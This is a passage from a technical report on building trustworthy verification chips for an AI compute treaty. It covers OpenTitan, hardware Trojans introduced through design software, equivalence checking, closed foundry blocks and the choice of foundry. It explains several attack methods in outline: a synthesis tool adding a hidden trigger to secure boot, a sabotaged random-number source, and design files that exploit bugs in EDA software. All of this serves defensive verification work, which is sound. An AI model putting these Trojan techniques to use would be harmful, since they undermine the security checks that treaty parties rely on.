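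Outsiders can reconstruct part of this by rerunning the published tests and measuring the coverage themselves, though EDA companies supply some of the software in the project's own test systems, and outsiders might have to buy licences for it. They can't reconstruct the tape-out checklists, because these concern what the engineers did before sending the chip to the foundry. The listed membership benefits don't include the finished layout or the foundry-specific blocks, so even a gold member may not have a complete description of the chip.

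A treaty party could probably obtain the documents if lowRISC cooperated. A government agency could buy a membership through a suitable company, or apply for the free tier for universities, non-profits and public organisations. That tier's benefits are negotiable and depend partly on what the applicant expects to contribute. lowRISC also reserves the right to change the terms, and a state would not want its access to evidence to depend on a membership scheme. The two treaty parties could instead sign a contract with lowRISC that gives both the same documents for as long as the chips are in use.

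If only one state has a company that is a gold member, that state might learn of a flaw from the early warnings while its rival still relies on the vulnerable chips. The contract should therefore require lowRISC to notify both parties at the same time.

### OpenTitan as a verification chip

The table compares Earl Grey with the previous section's requirements for a verification chip, using OpenTitan's datasheet and the project's other documents.

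| Requirement | What Earl Grey offers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A design both parties can inspect | Public RTL and firmware, but some reports, checklists and foundry-specific blocks are not public | Partly met |
| Secure boot | Signature checks that start from unchangeable ROM code | Met |
| Attestation | Signed hashes of the firmware that started, but no continuing proof that it is still running | Partly met |
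| Protection of secret keys | A key manager that hides root secrets from software, and controls on debugging | Met in the design |
| Random numbers | A generator with health checks | Met |
| A count that never goes down | Flash memory in which firmware could keep a count, but no dedicated counter for accelerator operations | Partly met |
| Months of logs | One megabyte of flash memory, with the option of storing signed logs elsewhere | Partly met |
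| Observation of accelerator traffic | Only low-speed connections, such as USB | Absent |
| Recomputing samples of AI work | A 100-megahertz processor and cryptographic circuits | Absent |
| Firmware approval by both parties | Separate roles for one Creator and one Owner, but no joint approval | Absent |
| A secure enclosure around the accelerator | Alerts inside the chip only | Absent |

New firmware could not add the missing functions because the hardware is far too slow. Ibex can execute at most about 100 million instructions a second, while random re-checks of a GPU's work would ideally take roughly ten trillion operations a second, or 100,000 times as many. Baker and colleagues estimate that a tap on a server's network connections would have to handle about 100 gigabytes a second. Earl Grey's USB port carries 12 megabits a second, less than a fifty-thousandth of that.

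OpenTitan could still serve as the root of trust within a larger verification chip. It would check the firmware, protect the keys and sign the reports, while other circuits observed the accelerator and repeated samples of its work. Those circuits would be new and probably much larger than OpenTitan. They would need their own audit, because OpenTitan would sign an incorrect count if the counting circuit produced one.

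Some gaps are easier to close. Baker and colleagues suggest a counter that can only go up and advances whenever the device runs without properly signed firmware. The verifier could read it during an inspection. They also suggest requesting attestation at random times and requiring a quick reply, so that the prover has no time to switch back to the approved firmware.

### Whether publication helps attackers

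Attackers can read a published design too. *SYNFI* (2022), a study of how OpenTitan withstands deliberately induced faults, makes this point and concludes that the chip's defences need rigorous verification. The danger is greater than for most software, because flaws in finished silicon are permanent. MacDonald and colleagues argue that the benefit of finding bugs outweighs the risk of abuse, since attackers can already use general-purpose AI models to write exploits.

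In an interview with The Stack, Dom Rizzo, a founder of OpenTitan who now runs the security company zeroRISC, defended publishing the design. He cited Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. The rule is sound for ciphers, but an attacker with the chip in hand can also use lasers and voltage spikes, and the design may show where to aim them. Mark Hayter of Rivos told The Stack that users of an open chip can install a temporary fix without waiting for the manufacturer. Such a fix would work only for firmware that can be changed, and under a treaty neither side should be able to change that firmware alone.

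Secrecy reduces the number of friendly experts who test a chip. One expert told Baker and colleagues about a hardware security laboratory that did "90%" of its attack testing on open-source systems, because they were easier to study and their developers were more willing to respond. A state may also steal a confidential design and gain knowledge that independent reviewers lack. Baker and colleagues cite reports that much of the intellectual property behind leading AI chips has already been stolen.

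Baker and colleagues suggest disclosing some verification methods for public testing and keeping others confidential. The prover would then have to worry about unknown checks as well as known ones. They consider this especially useful if there is too little time to make the published methods airtight.

The secret checks should stay outside the verification chip, because the prover needs to inspect everything inside it for backdoors. Without hiding any function in the prover's data centre, the verifier could keep secret its intelligence sources and some of the methods it uses to look for inconsistencies in the data it legitimately receives. It could also choose chips to examine at random and without notice.

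For the chip itself, the best protection is to finish the public audit before manufacture. A hundred scans at the price MacDonald and colleagues paid would cost about $15,000, which a state or an attacker could easily afford. Potential treaty parties could try such an audit on Earl Grey 2 while its designers can still change the circuits. They should pay particular attention to the ROM, which grows from 32 to 192 kilobytes in the new chip, according to OpenTitan's datasheet. If the designers fill that space, auditors will have to check six times as much code, none of which can be corrected after manufacture.

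## Checking what the design software did

Even if both parties have read a verification chip's RTL and found nothing wrong with it, a dishonest EDA program could have added a hardware Trojan to the layout. The Trojan would not appear in the RTL, and the layout, which the foundry works from, is far too large for anyone to read.

Ken Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, described the software version of this attack in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He altered a C compiler, the program that translates C source code into processor instructions, so that when it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this, so he also made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete them from the source. Anyone who compiled the clean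 source with the existing compiler got another altered compiler, which still added the password to a login program whose source was also clean.

In chip design, the RTL corresponds to the source code of the login program, and the synthesis program, which turns RTL into a netlist, corresponds to the compiler. If the synthesis program is closed, an attacker inside the company that sells it can skip Thompson's second change, because customers can't read its source. If the synthesis program is open, the attacker could hide the change in the compiler used to build it.

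Researchers have tried parts of this. In *CAD-Base*, Basu, Saeed and colleagues (2019) examined design software from the first synthesis step to the final manufacturing tests and concluded that every type of tool could introduce vulnerabilities, though to different degrees. They demonstrated attacks on several test circuits, including a commercial ARM processor. In *Can SOLARBURST go silicon?*, Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias (2026) studied tampering with the software that the tools depend on. They replaced libraries (ready-made pieces of code) used by Yosys, the main open synthesis program. One altered library secretly copied the chip design to another file, and another added a line to the RTL as Yosys read it.

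The added line made the netlist invalid, so any designer would have noticed it. The experiment shows that an attacker can tamper with the design between the source and the netlist, but not that the attacker can insert a working Trojan unnoticed. Hashmat and colleagues also used a model to list 717 possible attacks of a similar kind and rated 60 as highly feasible. None of the 60 is in the model's hardware Trojan category, and they instead involve disrupting the tools or tampering with the design in other ways.

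### Why rivals may not share the usual tools

Three American businesses dominate commercial EDA: Synopsys, Cadence and the former Mentor Graphics, which the German company Siemens now owns. The table lists some of their programs and some open alternatives.

| Step | Proprietary examples | Open examples | What a dishonest program could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Design Compiler, Genus | Yosys | Add gates that are not in the RTL |
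| Placement and routing | IC Compiler, Encounter | OpenROAD, Qrouter | Add or rearrange gates and wires |
| Timing analysis | PrimeTime, Tempus | OpenSTA, OpenTimer | Approve a circuit that is too slow for its clock |
| Equivalence checking | Conformal | Checking functions in Yosys | Report a match when there is none |
| Checking the layout | Calibre | KLayout, Magic, Netgen | Overlook an addition or a faulty connection |

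In late May 2025 the US Commerce Department told the three companies that they would need licences to sell chip design software to China. It lifted the requirement in early July, after a trade deal. The episode showed that one government could cut off a rival's access to the tools. If a treaty required China to repeat a build with Synopsys software, China could check the chip only with US permission. Even with permission, Chinese auditors would have to run a program from a company under American jurisdiction without being able to read its source code. American auditors would have the same objection to a closed Chinese tool.

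Both sides can download, read and keep a copy of open tools. They can also use a closed tool to design the chip if they have another way to check its output.

### Repeating the build

To repeat the build in an open design flow, the verifier takes the agreed RTL, compiles the tools from their published source on its own computers, and runs them with the same settings and foundry files as the designers. It then compares its layout with the one the designers want to send to the foundry. If the two files are identical, nobody has altered the designers' layout by hand, and the designers did not use doctored tools unless the verifier's copy was doctored in the same way.

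Honest builds often fail to match, for several reasons:

- Layout files in the common GDSII format contain the date of their creation.
- Placement programs may start from a random arrangement of the gates and improve it step by step, so a different starting point gives a different layout.
- Programs that divide the work among many processor cores may use whichever result arrives first.
- A different version of a tool or library, or slightly different rounding on another processor, can change an early decision and with it thousands of later ones.

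The dates are easy to remove. To deal with the other causes, the designers have to record every version and setting, fix the random starting points, and make the programs combine parallel results in a fixed order. This may slow the build, and the designers should plan for it from the beginning because they can't always reconstruct the settings of an old build. If the layouts still differ in a few places, the verifier can subtract one drawing from the other and examine what remains. If a program has placed most of the gates differently, subtraction won't help, and the verifier has to compare what the circuits do.

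Cost depends mainly on the size of the chip. Baker and colleagues cite an Amazon Web Services figure of 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for modern EDA work on a single design. Running that many cores for a week, at an assumed five cents per core-hour, would cost between about $170,000 and $840,000. A state could easily afford that, but a university could not afford it often. The figure also covers an entire large commercial project, and much of the computing probably goes into simulations that the verifier would not have to repeat just to compare layouts, so a small verification chip should need far less.

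Running a rival's files is also risky because EDA programs contain bugs. *HeisenTrojans* (2023) demonstrated that a malicious design file can exploit these bugs to take control of the computer that processes it. The verifier should therefore use a computer that isn't connected to its other systems. It should also read the build scripts. Hashmat and colleagues consider reproducible builds only a partial defence, because a malicious script will produce the same bad result every time.

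The same goes for a malicious tool. If both parties download the same sabotaged version of Yosys, their layouts will match. This is a real possibility because Yosys relies heavily on third-party code. Hashmat and colleagues found that about 90 per cent of the functions built into the program came from such code, and that some of its libraries had not been updated for more than ten years.

### Using independent toolchains

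David A. Wheeler worked out a defence against Thompson's attack in his doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). To check whether a compiler corresponds to its published source code, an auditor needs a second, unrelated compiler, which may be slow or basic as long as it does not contain the same sabotage.

First, the auditor uses the second compiler to translate the source code of the first. The resulting program should behave like the original compiler, but it will not be identical, because different compilers produce different instructions. The auditor then uses this new program to translate the same source code again. This second result should match the original compiler bit for bit, unless the original contains something that its source code does not, such as a backdoor of Thompson's kind. Wheeler tested the method on several compilers,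 including GCC, one of the most widely used.

To adapt the procedure to chips, a verifier can compile the source code of Yosys once with GCC and once with an unrelated compiler, ideally on a different make of processor. The two resulting versions of Yosys will contain different instructions but should do the same thing. The verifier then feeds the agreed RTL to both. If Yosys is deterministic, the two netlists should be identical, and a backdoor that only one compiler had inserted would make them differ.

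The method suits two states that distrust each other. Each can choose its own compiler and computers without telling the other in advance. To escape detection, an attacker would have to sabotage both sets of tools beforehand in exactly the same way. Wheeler points out that this reverses the usual problem in computer security, where the defender has to protect everything and the attacker needs only one weak point.

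The comparison would not reveal a Trojan in the source code of Yosys itself, since both versions would contain it. Someone has to read that code to find one. Basu and colleagues counted 821,466 lines in 2019, almost twice as many as in OpenTitan. At the 100 lines an hour assumed earlier for OpenTitan, one reader would need more than four years.

To guard against a Trojan in the tool's own source, the verifier can use two different synthesis programs, such as Yosys and Design Compiler. Their netlists will differ because each program simplifies logic in its own way, so the verifier has to prove that they compute the same function. The foundry can then make the chip from the commercial netlist, which will probably be smaller and faster, and the open one serves only as a reference. But the two programs may not be fully independent. Hashmat and colleagues note that Cadence, too, uses open-source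 and licensed third-party code in its products, so a single compromised library could end up in both toolchains.

### Proving that the netlist matches the source

Equivalence checking removes the need to trust the synthesis program. If the verifier can prove that the netlist does the same thing as the RTL, the program that produced the netlist can remain closed-source.

Take a small part of secure boot that decides whether the chip may run a piece of firmware. The RTL contains the rule

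allow = signature_ok AND version_ok

so the chip accepts firmware only if the signature is valid and the version is recent enough. Now suppose that a dishonest synthesis program adds a few dozen gates. They watch a 32-bit number that passes through the same part of the chip, for instance a field in the firmware's header, and also set "allow" to true when that number equals a secret value k. The netlist then computes

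allow = (signature_ok AND version_ok) OR (number = k)

The tester could try a million pieces of firmware with invalid signatures and a random number in each header. There are 2^32 possible numbers, or about 4.3 billion, so the chance that any of the tests contains k is about one in 4,300. A tester who suspected this field could try every value. But a real chip has thousands of signals that could hold a trigger, and a careful attacker would use a longer number or a sequence of numbers.

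An equivalence checker feeds the same inputs to both versions of the circuit and adds a gate whose output is 1 only when their values of "allow" differ. A solver, which is a program for logic problems, then searches for an input that produces that 1. It works backwards from the 1 rather than trying the numbers one by one. The two versions can differ only if the added comparison is true, which requires each of the 32 bits to match the corresponding bit of k. The solver therefore finds k almost immediately and reports it as a counterexample, along with an invalid signature. Without the added comparison, the solver would instead prove that no input makes the two versions differ.

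A whole chip also has registers, whose contents depend on what the chip did earlier. The checker usually pairs each register in the RTL with its counterpart in the netlist. It then proves for each pair that, if all the pairs agree now, that pair will still agree after the next clock tick. This splits one very large proof into thousands of small ones. A Trojan might use a register of its own, for example to count to a million before it acts. That register would have no counterpart in the RTL, so the verifier could ask what it is for.

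The pairing fails if the synthesis program has moved or merged registers to make the circuit faster. Commercial checkers can often read a list of these changes from the synthesis program, but an open checker may not be able to read the format. The designers could switch these optimisations off, but the chip would be somewhat slower. Multipliers are also difficult for solvers, and a chip that checks digital signatures may need large multipliers. Designers can help by preserving block boundaries in the netlist, so that the verifier can check each block separately.

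The verifier now has to trust the checker instead of the synthesis program. Basu and colleagues note that equivalence checking can detect the backdoors that earlier researchers inserted with malicious synthesis programs, but they also count verification software among the tools that an attacker could corrupt. If one company sells both programs, the checker could be made to ignore a backdoor that the synthesis program inserts. An open checker reduces this risk, especially if its solver writes out each step of the proof so that a much smaller program can check it. Someone would still need to review the code that translates the RTL and the netlist into logic. If Yosys did both the synthesis and the checking, a single error in how it reads RTL could affect both sides of the comparison, so a second program should read the files as well.

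Searching the netlist for suspicious patterns is less reliable than the proof. In *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2025) added Trojan-like circuits to netlists of the size used in industry, and the state-of-the-art machine-learning detectors they tried failed to find them. They built the test cases to be difficult, so the detectors may do better against less skilled attackers, but a treaty has to assume capable ones. Since the verifier has the RTL, it can compare the netlist with that instead of guessing what a Trojan looks like.

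Verified synthesis would remove the need to check each netlist. Lutsig, a research compiler that Andreas Lööw presented in 2021, translates Verilog RTL into netlists, and a computer-checked proof shows that, for every design Lutsig accepts, the netlist behaves as the source prescribes. But Lutsig accepts only part of Verilog and produces netlists for FPGAs, so someone would have to extend both the program and the proof before a foundry could use the results. For a single verification chip, checking one netlist is probably easier than verifying a complete synthesis program. Lutsig's approach would be more useful if the parties expected to approve many designs over the years.

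### What an equivalence proof leaves unchecked

Other programs change the circuit after synthesis. They strengthen weak signals, distribute the clock and connect the registers for factory tests. The verifier should therefore compare the RTL with the final netlist rather than the one synthesis produced. It then has to confirm that the layout contains that netlist and nothing else. A layout-versus-schematic check does this by identifying the transistors and wires in the layout and working out how they are connected. The check depends on the foundry's description of its process, which may be confidential, and it does not show whether the finished silicon matches the layout.

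An equivalence proof treats every signal as an exact 0 or 1 that arrives on time, so a layout with the right connections can pass and still behave wrongly. In the 84-bit counter described at the beginning, a carry may have to travel from the lowest digit to the highest within one clock tick, just as adding 1 to 999,999 changes every digit. If the carry arrives too late, the chip stores a wrong total. Timing analysis is supposed to rule this out, but Hashmat and colleagues describe an untested scenario in which a compromised library could make a timing program accept a circuit that is too slow. The resulting chip might pass most tests and miscount only when it is hot. The verifier can repeat the analysis with an independent program, but both programs would rely on the foundry's figures for the speed of each gate.

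Some Trojans are analogue, meaning they respond to a physical quantity such as temperature or delay. The logical description of the circuit doesn't include such quantities, so an equivalence checker can't represent them. The verifier would have to look for these Trojans in the layout or the silicon.

A correct netlist can also leak secrets. The power that a chip consumes depends slightly on the data it is processing, and an attacker who measures it often enough may be able to work out a key. A common defence is masking, in which the chip splits each secret into several random parts and computes with them separately, so that its power consumption no longer depends on the secret. The extra gates are logically redundant, so a synthesis program that looks for savings may recombine the parts. The smaller circuit will still pass the equivalence check because it computes the same function. Synthesis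 can also remove a duplicate register that the designers included to detect attacks with lasers or voltage spikes, and the circuit will again pass the check.

An optimiser could therefore remove a chip's protection, by accident or by malicious design, without changing the chip's logical behaviour. The designers can mark the gates that the software must not simplify, and the verifier can check that they are still in the final netlist. To find out how much information a chip actually leaks, someone has to measure the power consumption of manufactured samples.

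### HEP, a security chip made with open tools

The German HEP project tested how much of a security chip's development could be done with open tools. The Federal Ministry of Education and Research funded the project, which began in March 2021. The partners included several universities, the Fraunhofer and Leibniz research organisations, and companies such as Elektrobit and Swissbit. They wanted a hardware security module, mainly for use in cars. IHP, a Leibniz institute in Frankfurt (Oder) with its own production line, manufactured the chip.

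*Evaluating an open-source hardware approach from HDL to GDS* (Henkes, Reith and colleagues, 2024) describes a chip containing VexRiscv, an open processor design, with 256 kilobytes of memory, a circuit for AES encryption and special instructions for the large numbers used in signatures. The team used Yosys to produce the netlist and OpenROAD to produce the layout. The first version measured 11.5 square millimetres, of which memory took up 10.2. The second version added masking to the AES circuit. The team had working chips after about a year and a half.

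Several steps remained closed in the first two versions:

| Step | What the team used | What this means for an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry files | IHP's proprietary PDK | Outsiders could not repeat the build without IHP's permission |
| Connecting registers for factory tests | Commercial EDA tools | A closed program changed the circuit after synthesis |
| Checking the layout against manufacturing rules and the netlist | Proprietary tools, because the PDK had no settings for the open ones | Outsiders had to accept the reported result |
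| Filling empty areas with metal, which manufacturing requires | IHP's proprietary tools | The foundry changed the layout after the designers had finished |

The connection for factory tests is the most sensitive of these. It links the registers in a long chain, so technicians can push test data in at one end and read the registers' contents at the other. Like OpenTitan's debugging functions, it could also help an attacker steal keys. HEP's researchers studied this danger on other chips. They used optical measurements to locate registers and read their contents, even when the test mode was off. An auditor would want to know exactly what the commercial tool had added. An equivalence check with the test mode off could show that normal operation was unchanged, but the auditor would have to examine the test mode separately.

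The proprietary checks found no errors in the layout the open tools had produced. This is encouraging evidence that the tools work, although it comes from the project itself and concerns a modest chip. The team had to turn off the part of the software that chooses the best size for each gate because of a bug, and they settled for a target of 25 megahertz, a quarter of OpenTitan's speed. The chip also lacked two things a verification chip needs, permanent memory and a trustworthy random number generator, because the team found no suitable open designs for either.

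HEP did more to protect its logic than to make it fast. The team formally proved properties of VexRiscv and found several bugs and gaps, some of them already known. The AES circuit has too many possible states to verify in one piece, so they divided it into steps and verified each one. They also wrote a program that adds masking to a design semi-automatically. According to RISC-V International's *Research consortium sets standards in the field of open source hardware*, they extended SpinalHDL, the language in which they wrote the chip, so that later design steps would not delete security features as unnecessary. When Henkes and colleagues wrote their paper, they had tested the masking on an FPGA and still planned to test it on the finished chips.

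The team published the design and packed the tools into a container, a bundle that recreates their software environment on another computer. In late 2023 it taped out another version with a new, open PDK from IHP. Outsiders can download that version's build files and try to repeat the steps that produced the layout, which they could not do with the earlier versions. Henkes and colleagues expected open software to take over most of the remaining closed steps, but at the time the program that connects the registers for testing had no open replacement.

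OpenTitan could not simply have followed the same route. HEP chose SpinalHDL partly because Yosys did not yet handle SystemVerilog reliably, and OpenTitan's RTL is in SystemVerilog. A converter can translate it into the older Verilog, but the converter is one more program to check. Henkes and colleagues assume that OpenTitan's makers most likely used commercial EDA tools. For such a chip, the practical choice at present is to produce the netlist with commercial tools and have each party check it against the RTL with its own software. Both parties need the final netlist and the foundry's description of every gate in it for this check, and OpenTitan's public files include neither for the production chip.

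## What the foundry keeps closed and how to choose one

A foundry cannot manufacture a chip from RTL alone. The line of code that adds to the operation counter does not describe the transistors that do the adding, the storage that keeps the total when the power is off, or the circuit that drives the clock. Designers get these parts from the foundry or from companies that adapt their products to its process. Foundries typically release their PDKs only under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to SkillSurf's *Introduction to the PDKs*. Ready-made blocks usually come on similar terms.

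| Part | Usual owner | What an outside auditor can see | Why the owner restricts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cells, the ready-made gates and registers of the netlist | Foundry or library company | Their logic, often without the transistors | The shapes reveal details of the process, and the library is a product |
| Memory macros, ready-made blocks of working memory | Foundry or memory company | Size, speed and connections | Dense memory is a selling point |
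| Flash and one-time programmable storage | Foundry or specialist company | Connections and commands | It needs special manufacturing steps, and details could help thieves extract keys |
| Analogue sensors, clocks and voltage regulators | Chip vendor | Connections and alarm signals | An attacker who knows a sensor's limits can stay within them |
| Noise source for random numbers | Chip vendor | The output, sometimes the principle | It is a commercial design, and attackers might learn how to influence it |
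| Input and output pads | Foundry or library company | Positions and electrical limits | Their protection against static electricity depends on the process |
| Mask preparation | Foundry and mask maker | Usually nothing | The recipes embody years of experiments |

A state could sign a non-disclosure agreement like any other customer, but it might then be unable to show its findings to the other state. The contract for a verification chip should therefore give both states access from the start.

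A mask differs from the approved layout even when nobody has tampered with it. The light that prints the patterns often has a wavelength longer than the lines are wide, which rounds corners and shortens lines. Foundry software compensates by distorting the shapes during mask preparation. To compare the mask with the layout, the verifier has to repeat this correction or simulate what the mask would print.

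### The closed parts of OpenTitan

Even chips based on OpenTitan have to include closed blocks from the chip vendor and the foundry, according to lowRISC's *Silicon Commons*. Google therefore overstated the chip's openness when it credited it with "a fully transparent design and origin" at the start of production. In Electronic Design's *Open for Business*, Dom Rizzo explains that the partners filled gaps in the open design late in the project with proprietary blocks that were not worth developing from scratch.

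One such block is the flash memory. OpenTitan's *Flash Controller HWIP Technical Specification* describes an open controller connected to a closed memory through a closed wrapper. Besides firmware, the memory holds two pages of secret seeds, one for the Silicon Creator and one for the Silicon Owner. The key manager derives keys from these seeds. The open controller restricts software's access to the pages but relies on the closed memory to store them. A sabotaged memory could return seeds that its maker already knows.

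OpenTitan's *OTP Controller Technical Specification* divides the one-time programmable memory similarly. The open controller scrambles secrets and checks for changes, while the closed block stores the data and has to resist probing, power measurements and induced faults. The scrambling offers little protection against the foundry because it relies on a netlist constant that is the same in every chip and that the foundry can work out from the layout.

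The chip vendor also supplies the Analog Sensor Top, a block that generates the clocks, regulates the voltage, produces raw random bits and contains the sensors that detect physical attacks. OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification* leaves Nuvoton to turn most of the countermeasures on or off through register settings, which the ROM code copies into the block at start-up. An auditor can read that code but needs Nuvoton's documentation to tell which settings disable a sensor. The auditor also needs the list of responses to each alarm, because the ROM code's options range from halting the chip to ignoring the alarm.

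A predictable noise source could do even more damage, since anyone who can predict the random bits can predict the keys made from them. OpenTitan's *ENTROPY_SRC HWIP Technical Specification* describes the open-source circuit that checks the source's raw output for stuck bits, an excess of ones or zeros, and correlations between channels or successive bits. The circuit then uses a hash function to condense 2,048 raw bits into 384.

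These tests are good at finding a broken source but not a sabotaged one. Suppose the source secretly runs a cipher with 2^40 possible starting values. Its output would pass the tests, yet an attacker who tried a billion starting values a second would try them all in less than 20 minutes. The chip would otherwise work normally. The FPGA version of OpenTitan, for example, has no analogue noise source and uses a pseudo-random sequence instead.

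To rule out such sabotage, the verifier needs the circuit of the noise source and a physical explanation of why its output is random. One common design is the ring oscillator, a loop of gates whose signal keeps flipping at intervals that heat makes slightly irregular. *On Entropy and Bit Patterns of Ring Oscillator Jitter* (Saarinen, 2021) shows how to calculate the randomness from the size of the irregularities, which the verifier could measure on sample chips. The parties can also mix in their own random numbers when they generate a chip's keys.

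Anyone who simulates the public design gets open substitutes for the closed blocks. OpenTitan's *lowRISC Hardware Primitives* explains how a manufacturer swaps in its own versions, which it can keep outside the public repository. Outsiders' tests and equivalence proofs therefore don't cover what is inside the closed blocks. The swap can also introduce errors, because if nobody specifies which version of a block to use, the build program chooses one and prints a warning. OpenTitan advises manufacturers to treat the warning as an error, and an auditor should ask for a record of every choice.

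Earl Grey 2 will concentrate more of this trust in a single block. OpenTitan plans to replace the flash and the one-time programmable memory with resistive memory, which stores each bit as a high or low resistance. The firmware, permanent secrets and life-cycle state would then all depend on the same memory technology and the vendor's error correction.

### Open PDKs in 2026

With an open PDK, an auditor can examine many of the cells, pads and memories that are normally confidential. The table lists the main kits and largely follows a comparison that IHP (2025) presented in December.

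| PDK | Process and foundry | Published blocks | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKY130 | 130 nm, SkyWater, United States | Several cell libraries and a full set of pads; memories come partly from other projects | Proven in open-source tape-outs |
| SG13G2 | 130 nm, IHP, Germany | Basic cells, a full set of pads and six memories | Preview |
| GF180MCU | 180 nm, GlobalFoundries, United States | Two cell libraries and pads | Experimental preview |
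| ICsprout 55 | 55 nm, ICsprout, China | 745 cells | Released in October 2025 |

The label "preview" is a serious limitation for a treaty chip. IHP's *130nm BiCMOS Open Source PDK* said that customers had used the underlying process to make many designs in significant quantities, but that IHP did not yet intend the open kit for production. Google's *GlobalFoundries GF180MCU Open Source PDK* likewise describes the two companies' kit as an alpha version. People use these kits mostly for teaching and research. The chip designers' society IEEE SSCS chose GF180MCU for its 2026 design contest, and slides from the open-source conference FOSDEM show that IHP reserved its free production runs in 2025 for non-economic purposes.

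ICsprout's kit is the most advanced of the four. The ECOS Team (2025), which announced the release, says the Zhejiang provincial government and Zhejiang University founded the company in 2021. Designers taped out a first test chip in June 2025. The Free Silicon Conference (2025) reported prices of $1,400 to $5,600 per square millimetre. IHP's comparison describes the kit as having "abstracted views", which normally show a cell's outline and connections but not its transistors. If that is all ICsprout publishes, an auditor could repeat the layout but not check the cells.

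Open PDKs leave other gaps. The largest of IHP's six memories holds 16 kilobytes, so OpenTitan's 128 kilobytes of main memory would require eight of them. Permanent storage is another gap, and HEP had to do without it. One version of SKY130 offers resistive memory, but a designer would still have to show that it keeps keys safe. An open PDK also doesn't include details of how the foundry prepares the masks or sets its machines.

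Two states need to convince each other rather than the public, so a mature proprietary PDK may be the better choice for them if the foundry lets both examine all of it. However, far fewer independent experts could then look for mistakes.

### What an older process can still do

The same circuit needs a larger chip on an older process. In theory, it takes up about 20 times as much area at 130 nanometres as at 28. At 130 nanometres, a megabyte of the working memory that Henkes and colleagues used for HEP would take up about 41 square millimetres.

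Chips made on older processes also use more power, because they run at higher voltages and the energy needed to switch a wire grows with the square of the voltage. If a recent process runs at 0.8 volts, switching the same wire at GF180MCU's 3.3 volts takes about 17 times as much energy. The extra power is unlikely to matter for a small chip beside an accelerator that consumes hundreds of watts. HEP's 25 megahertz is a poor guide to how an older process affects speed, because of the bug in its design software.

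Secure boot, attestation, signed logs and the simple counter don't need a fast chip. But an H100 performs about 80 million operations during one tick of a 25-megahertz clock, so the chip would have to add up batch totals rather than count operations one by one.

Keeping up with network traffic is harder. A simple circuit for SHA-256, a standard hash function, processes roughly one byte per clock cycle, or 100 megabytes a second at 100 megahertz. This is a thousandth of the traffic that Baker and colleagues expect at a network tap. An older chip could therefore hash a small random sample of the traffic, but a faster component would have to receive the data first.

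A chip would need about 50,000 multiply-and-add circuits running at 100 megahertz to re-check the accelerator's arithmetic at the rate Petrie and Aarne consider ideal. At an assumed 0.01 square millimetres each, the circuits would cover 500 square millimetres, more than 40 times the area of the first HEP chip. A tenth as many circuits would fit on 50 square millimetres, but the chip would then need about ten times as many training steps to have the same chance of catching a fraud. That might be acceptable, because training runs have many steps.

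An older process would therefore be enough for a first treaty that only requires recording and light checks. A full guarantee processor probably needs a newer process and a proprietary PDK. The designers could also split the work between an open root of trust made on an older process and a faster chip beside it. The Leibniz Association's *Open chiplet design* (2026) describes an open design kit, released by IHP in July 2026, for combining separate pieces of silicon in one package.

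### Choosing the foundry

OpenTitan's design does not tie it to one manufacturer. lowRISC offers to adapt it to other processes and foundries, although each move requires new closed blocks and a new review of them. The parties can therefore choose the foundry partly on political grounds.

| Arrangement | What it assures the verifier | What it assures the prover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
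| A foundry the verifier trusts | That nobody weakened the chip to produce false reports | Little | The verifier's government could add a backdoor |
| A foundry in a third country | That the prover does not control production | That the verifier does not control production | Either side could pressure or infiltrate the foundry |
| A nationally accredited foundry | That its own government has vetted the site, if the verifier is that government | Little, if the prover is a rival | A rival has no reason to trust the accreditation |
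| Production that both parties watch | That the foundry used the agreed masks and wafers | The same | Observers may not recognise a harmful process setting |

The US Department of Defense uses the Trusted Foundry programme, the best-known accreditation scheme, to identify suppliers that can make chips for sensitive systems while protecting the chips from tampering and the designs from theft. The course slides *SkyWater Open Source PDK* describe SkyWater as accredited and American-owned. Accreditation covers a supplier's sites, staff and procedures, but does not prove that a particular chip is free of Trojans.

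This fits export controls well, because the American government is the verifier and needs to convince only itself. In a treaty with China, SkyWater's close relationship with the Pentagon would make Chinese auditors more suspicious. American auditors would have similar doubts about ICsprout, which a Chinese provincial government helped to found. Accreditation also has to account for changes of ownership. For example, the quantum-computing company IonQ agreed to buy SkyWater in January 2026.

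IHP is in Germany, which is a third country but also an American ally, so China might not regard it as neutral. A more neutral country might lack a suitable foundry, or its foundry might depend on equipment and service engineers from one of the two sides. A third country would probably work best if both parties watched production there instead of relying on its neutrality.

Joint oversight would begin with the layout file. Both parties compute its hash and confirm that the foundry has received the same file. They repeat or observe the mask preparation, examine the finished masks and put them under two seals. During production, they count the wafers, seal the containers between steps and compare the machine settings with an agreed list. Finally, they choose chips at random for a laboratory to take apart.

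A 200-millimetre wafer, a common size for older processes, has room for about 2,000 chips as large as the second HEP version. A million accelerators would therefore need a manageable 500 or so wafers, plus extras to replace defective chips. However, *Low Cost Open Source MPW Access with IHP 130nm BiCMOS OpenPDK* (Grabinski, 2025) gives turnaround times of six to eight months for IHP's shared runs. Each side would need four or five inspectors to keep one beside the wafers day and night. The parties should pay for their own wafers, because inspectors on a shared run would see other customers' designs.

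Observers can miss changes that leave every mask intact. For example, a foundry can weaken a circuit by changing how many foreign atoms it adds to make parts of the silicon conduct, which is called doping. To notice this, observers need to understand the process well, so the foundry has to reveal settings it normally keeps secret. A foundry is more likely to agree to this for a 130-nanometre process, because competitors and rival states would learn less from it than from the process that makes the accelerators.

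## Inspecting the finished silicon

Inspectors who watch a foundry at work can confirm which masks and wafers it used. Finding out what it produced requires looking inside the chips, because package markings prove very little. Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, recalls investigating a faulty batch of microSD cards, all labelled as the same Kingston product. When he dissolved the packages in acid, he found many different chips inside.

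Two treaty parties are better placed than Huang was because they can agree beforehand on what the package should contain. They still have to decide how many chips to destroy for inspection and how much to rely on methods that leave a chip intact but show less of it.

### Taking a chip apart

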